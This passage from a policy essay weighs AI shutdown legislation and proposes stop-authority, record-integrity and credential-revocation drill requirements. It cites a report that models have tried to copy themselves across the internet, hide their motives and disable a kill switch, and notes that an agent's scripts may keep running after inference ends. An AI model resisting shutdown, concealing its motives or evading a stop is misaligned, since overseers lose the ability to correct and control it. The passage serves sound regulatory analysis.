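Opponents can reply that a train doesn't resist its brakes, while an AI model may resist a shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. A successful shutdown test on a cooperative model is therefore weak evidence that an uncooperative one would stop. Engineers also have no failure rate for a model's conduct, so regulators can't require a performance level the way machinery standards do.

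Writing detailed rules too early could also do harm. If a rule defined a stop as ending inference, a company could comply while the agent's scripts kept running, and firms might then design to satisfy the rule instead of to reduce the hazard. The House bill would give the government 90 days to write its first rules. ISO's revision of its general machinery standard has run late, even though machine builders know far more about presses than anyone knows about agents.

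This case for waiting is strong for reliability figures and a general definition of an agent's safe state, but much weaker for the parts of a stop that don't depend on the model. A legislature could already require that a named person has the authority to stop an agent, that the agent can't edit its own stop record, and that somebody inspects the job before a restart. It could also require a company to revoke an agent's credentials in a drill every few months and record how long it took and what kept running. Those records would supply the measurements that a stricter standard needs.
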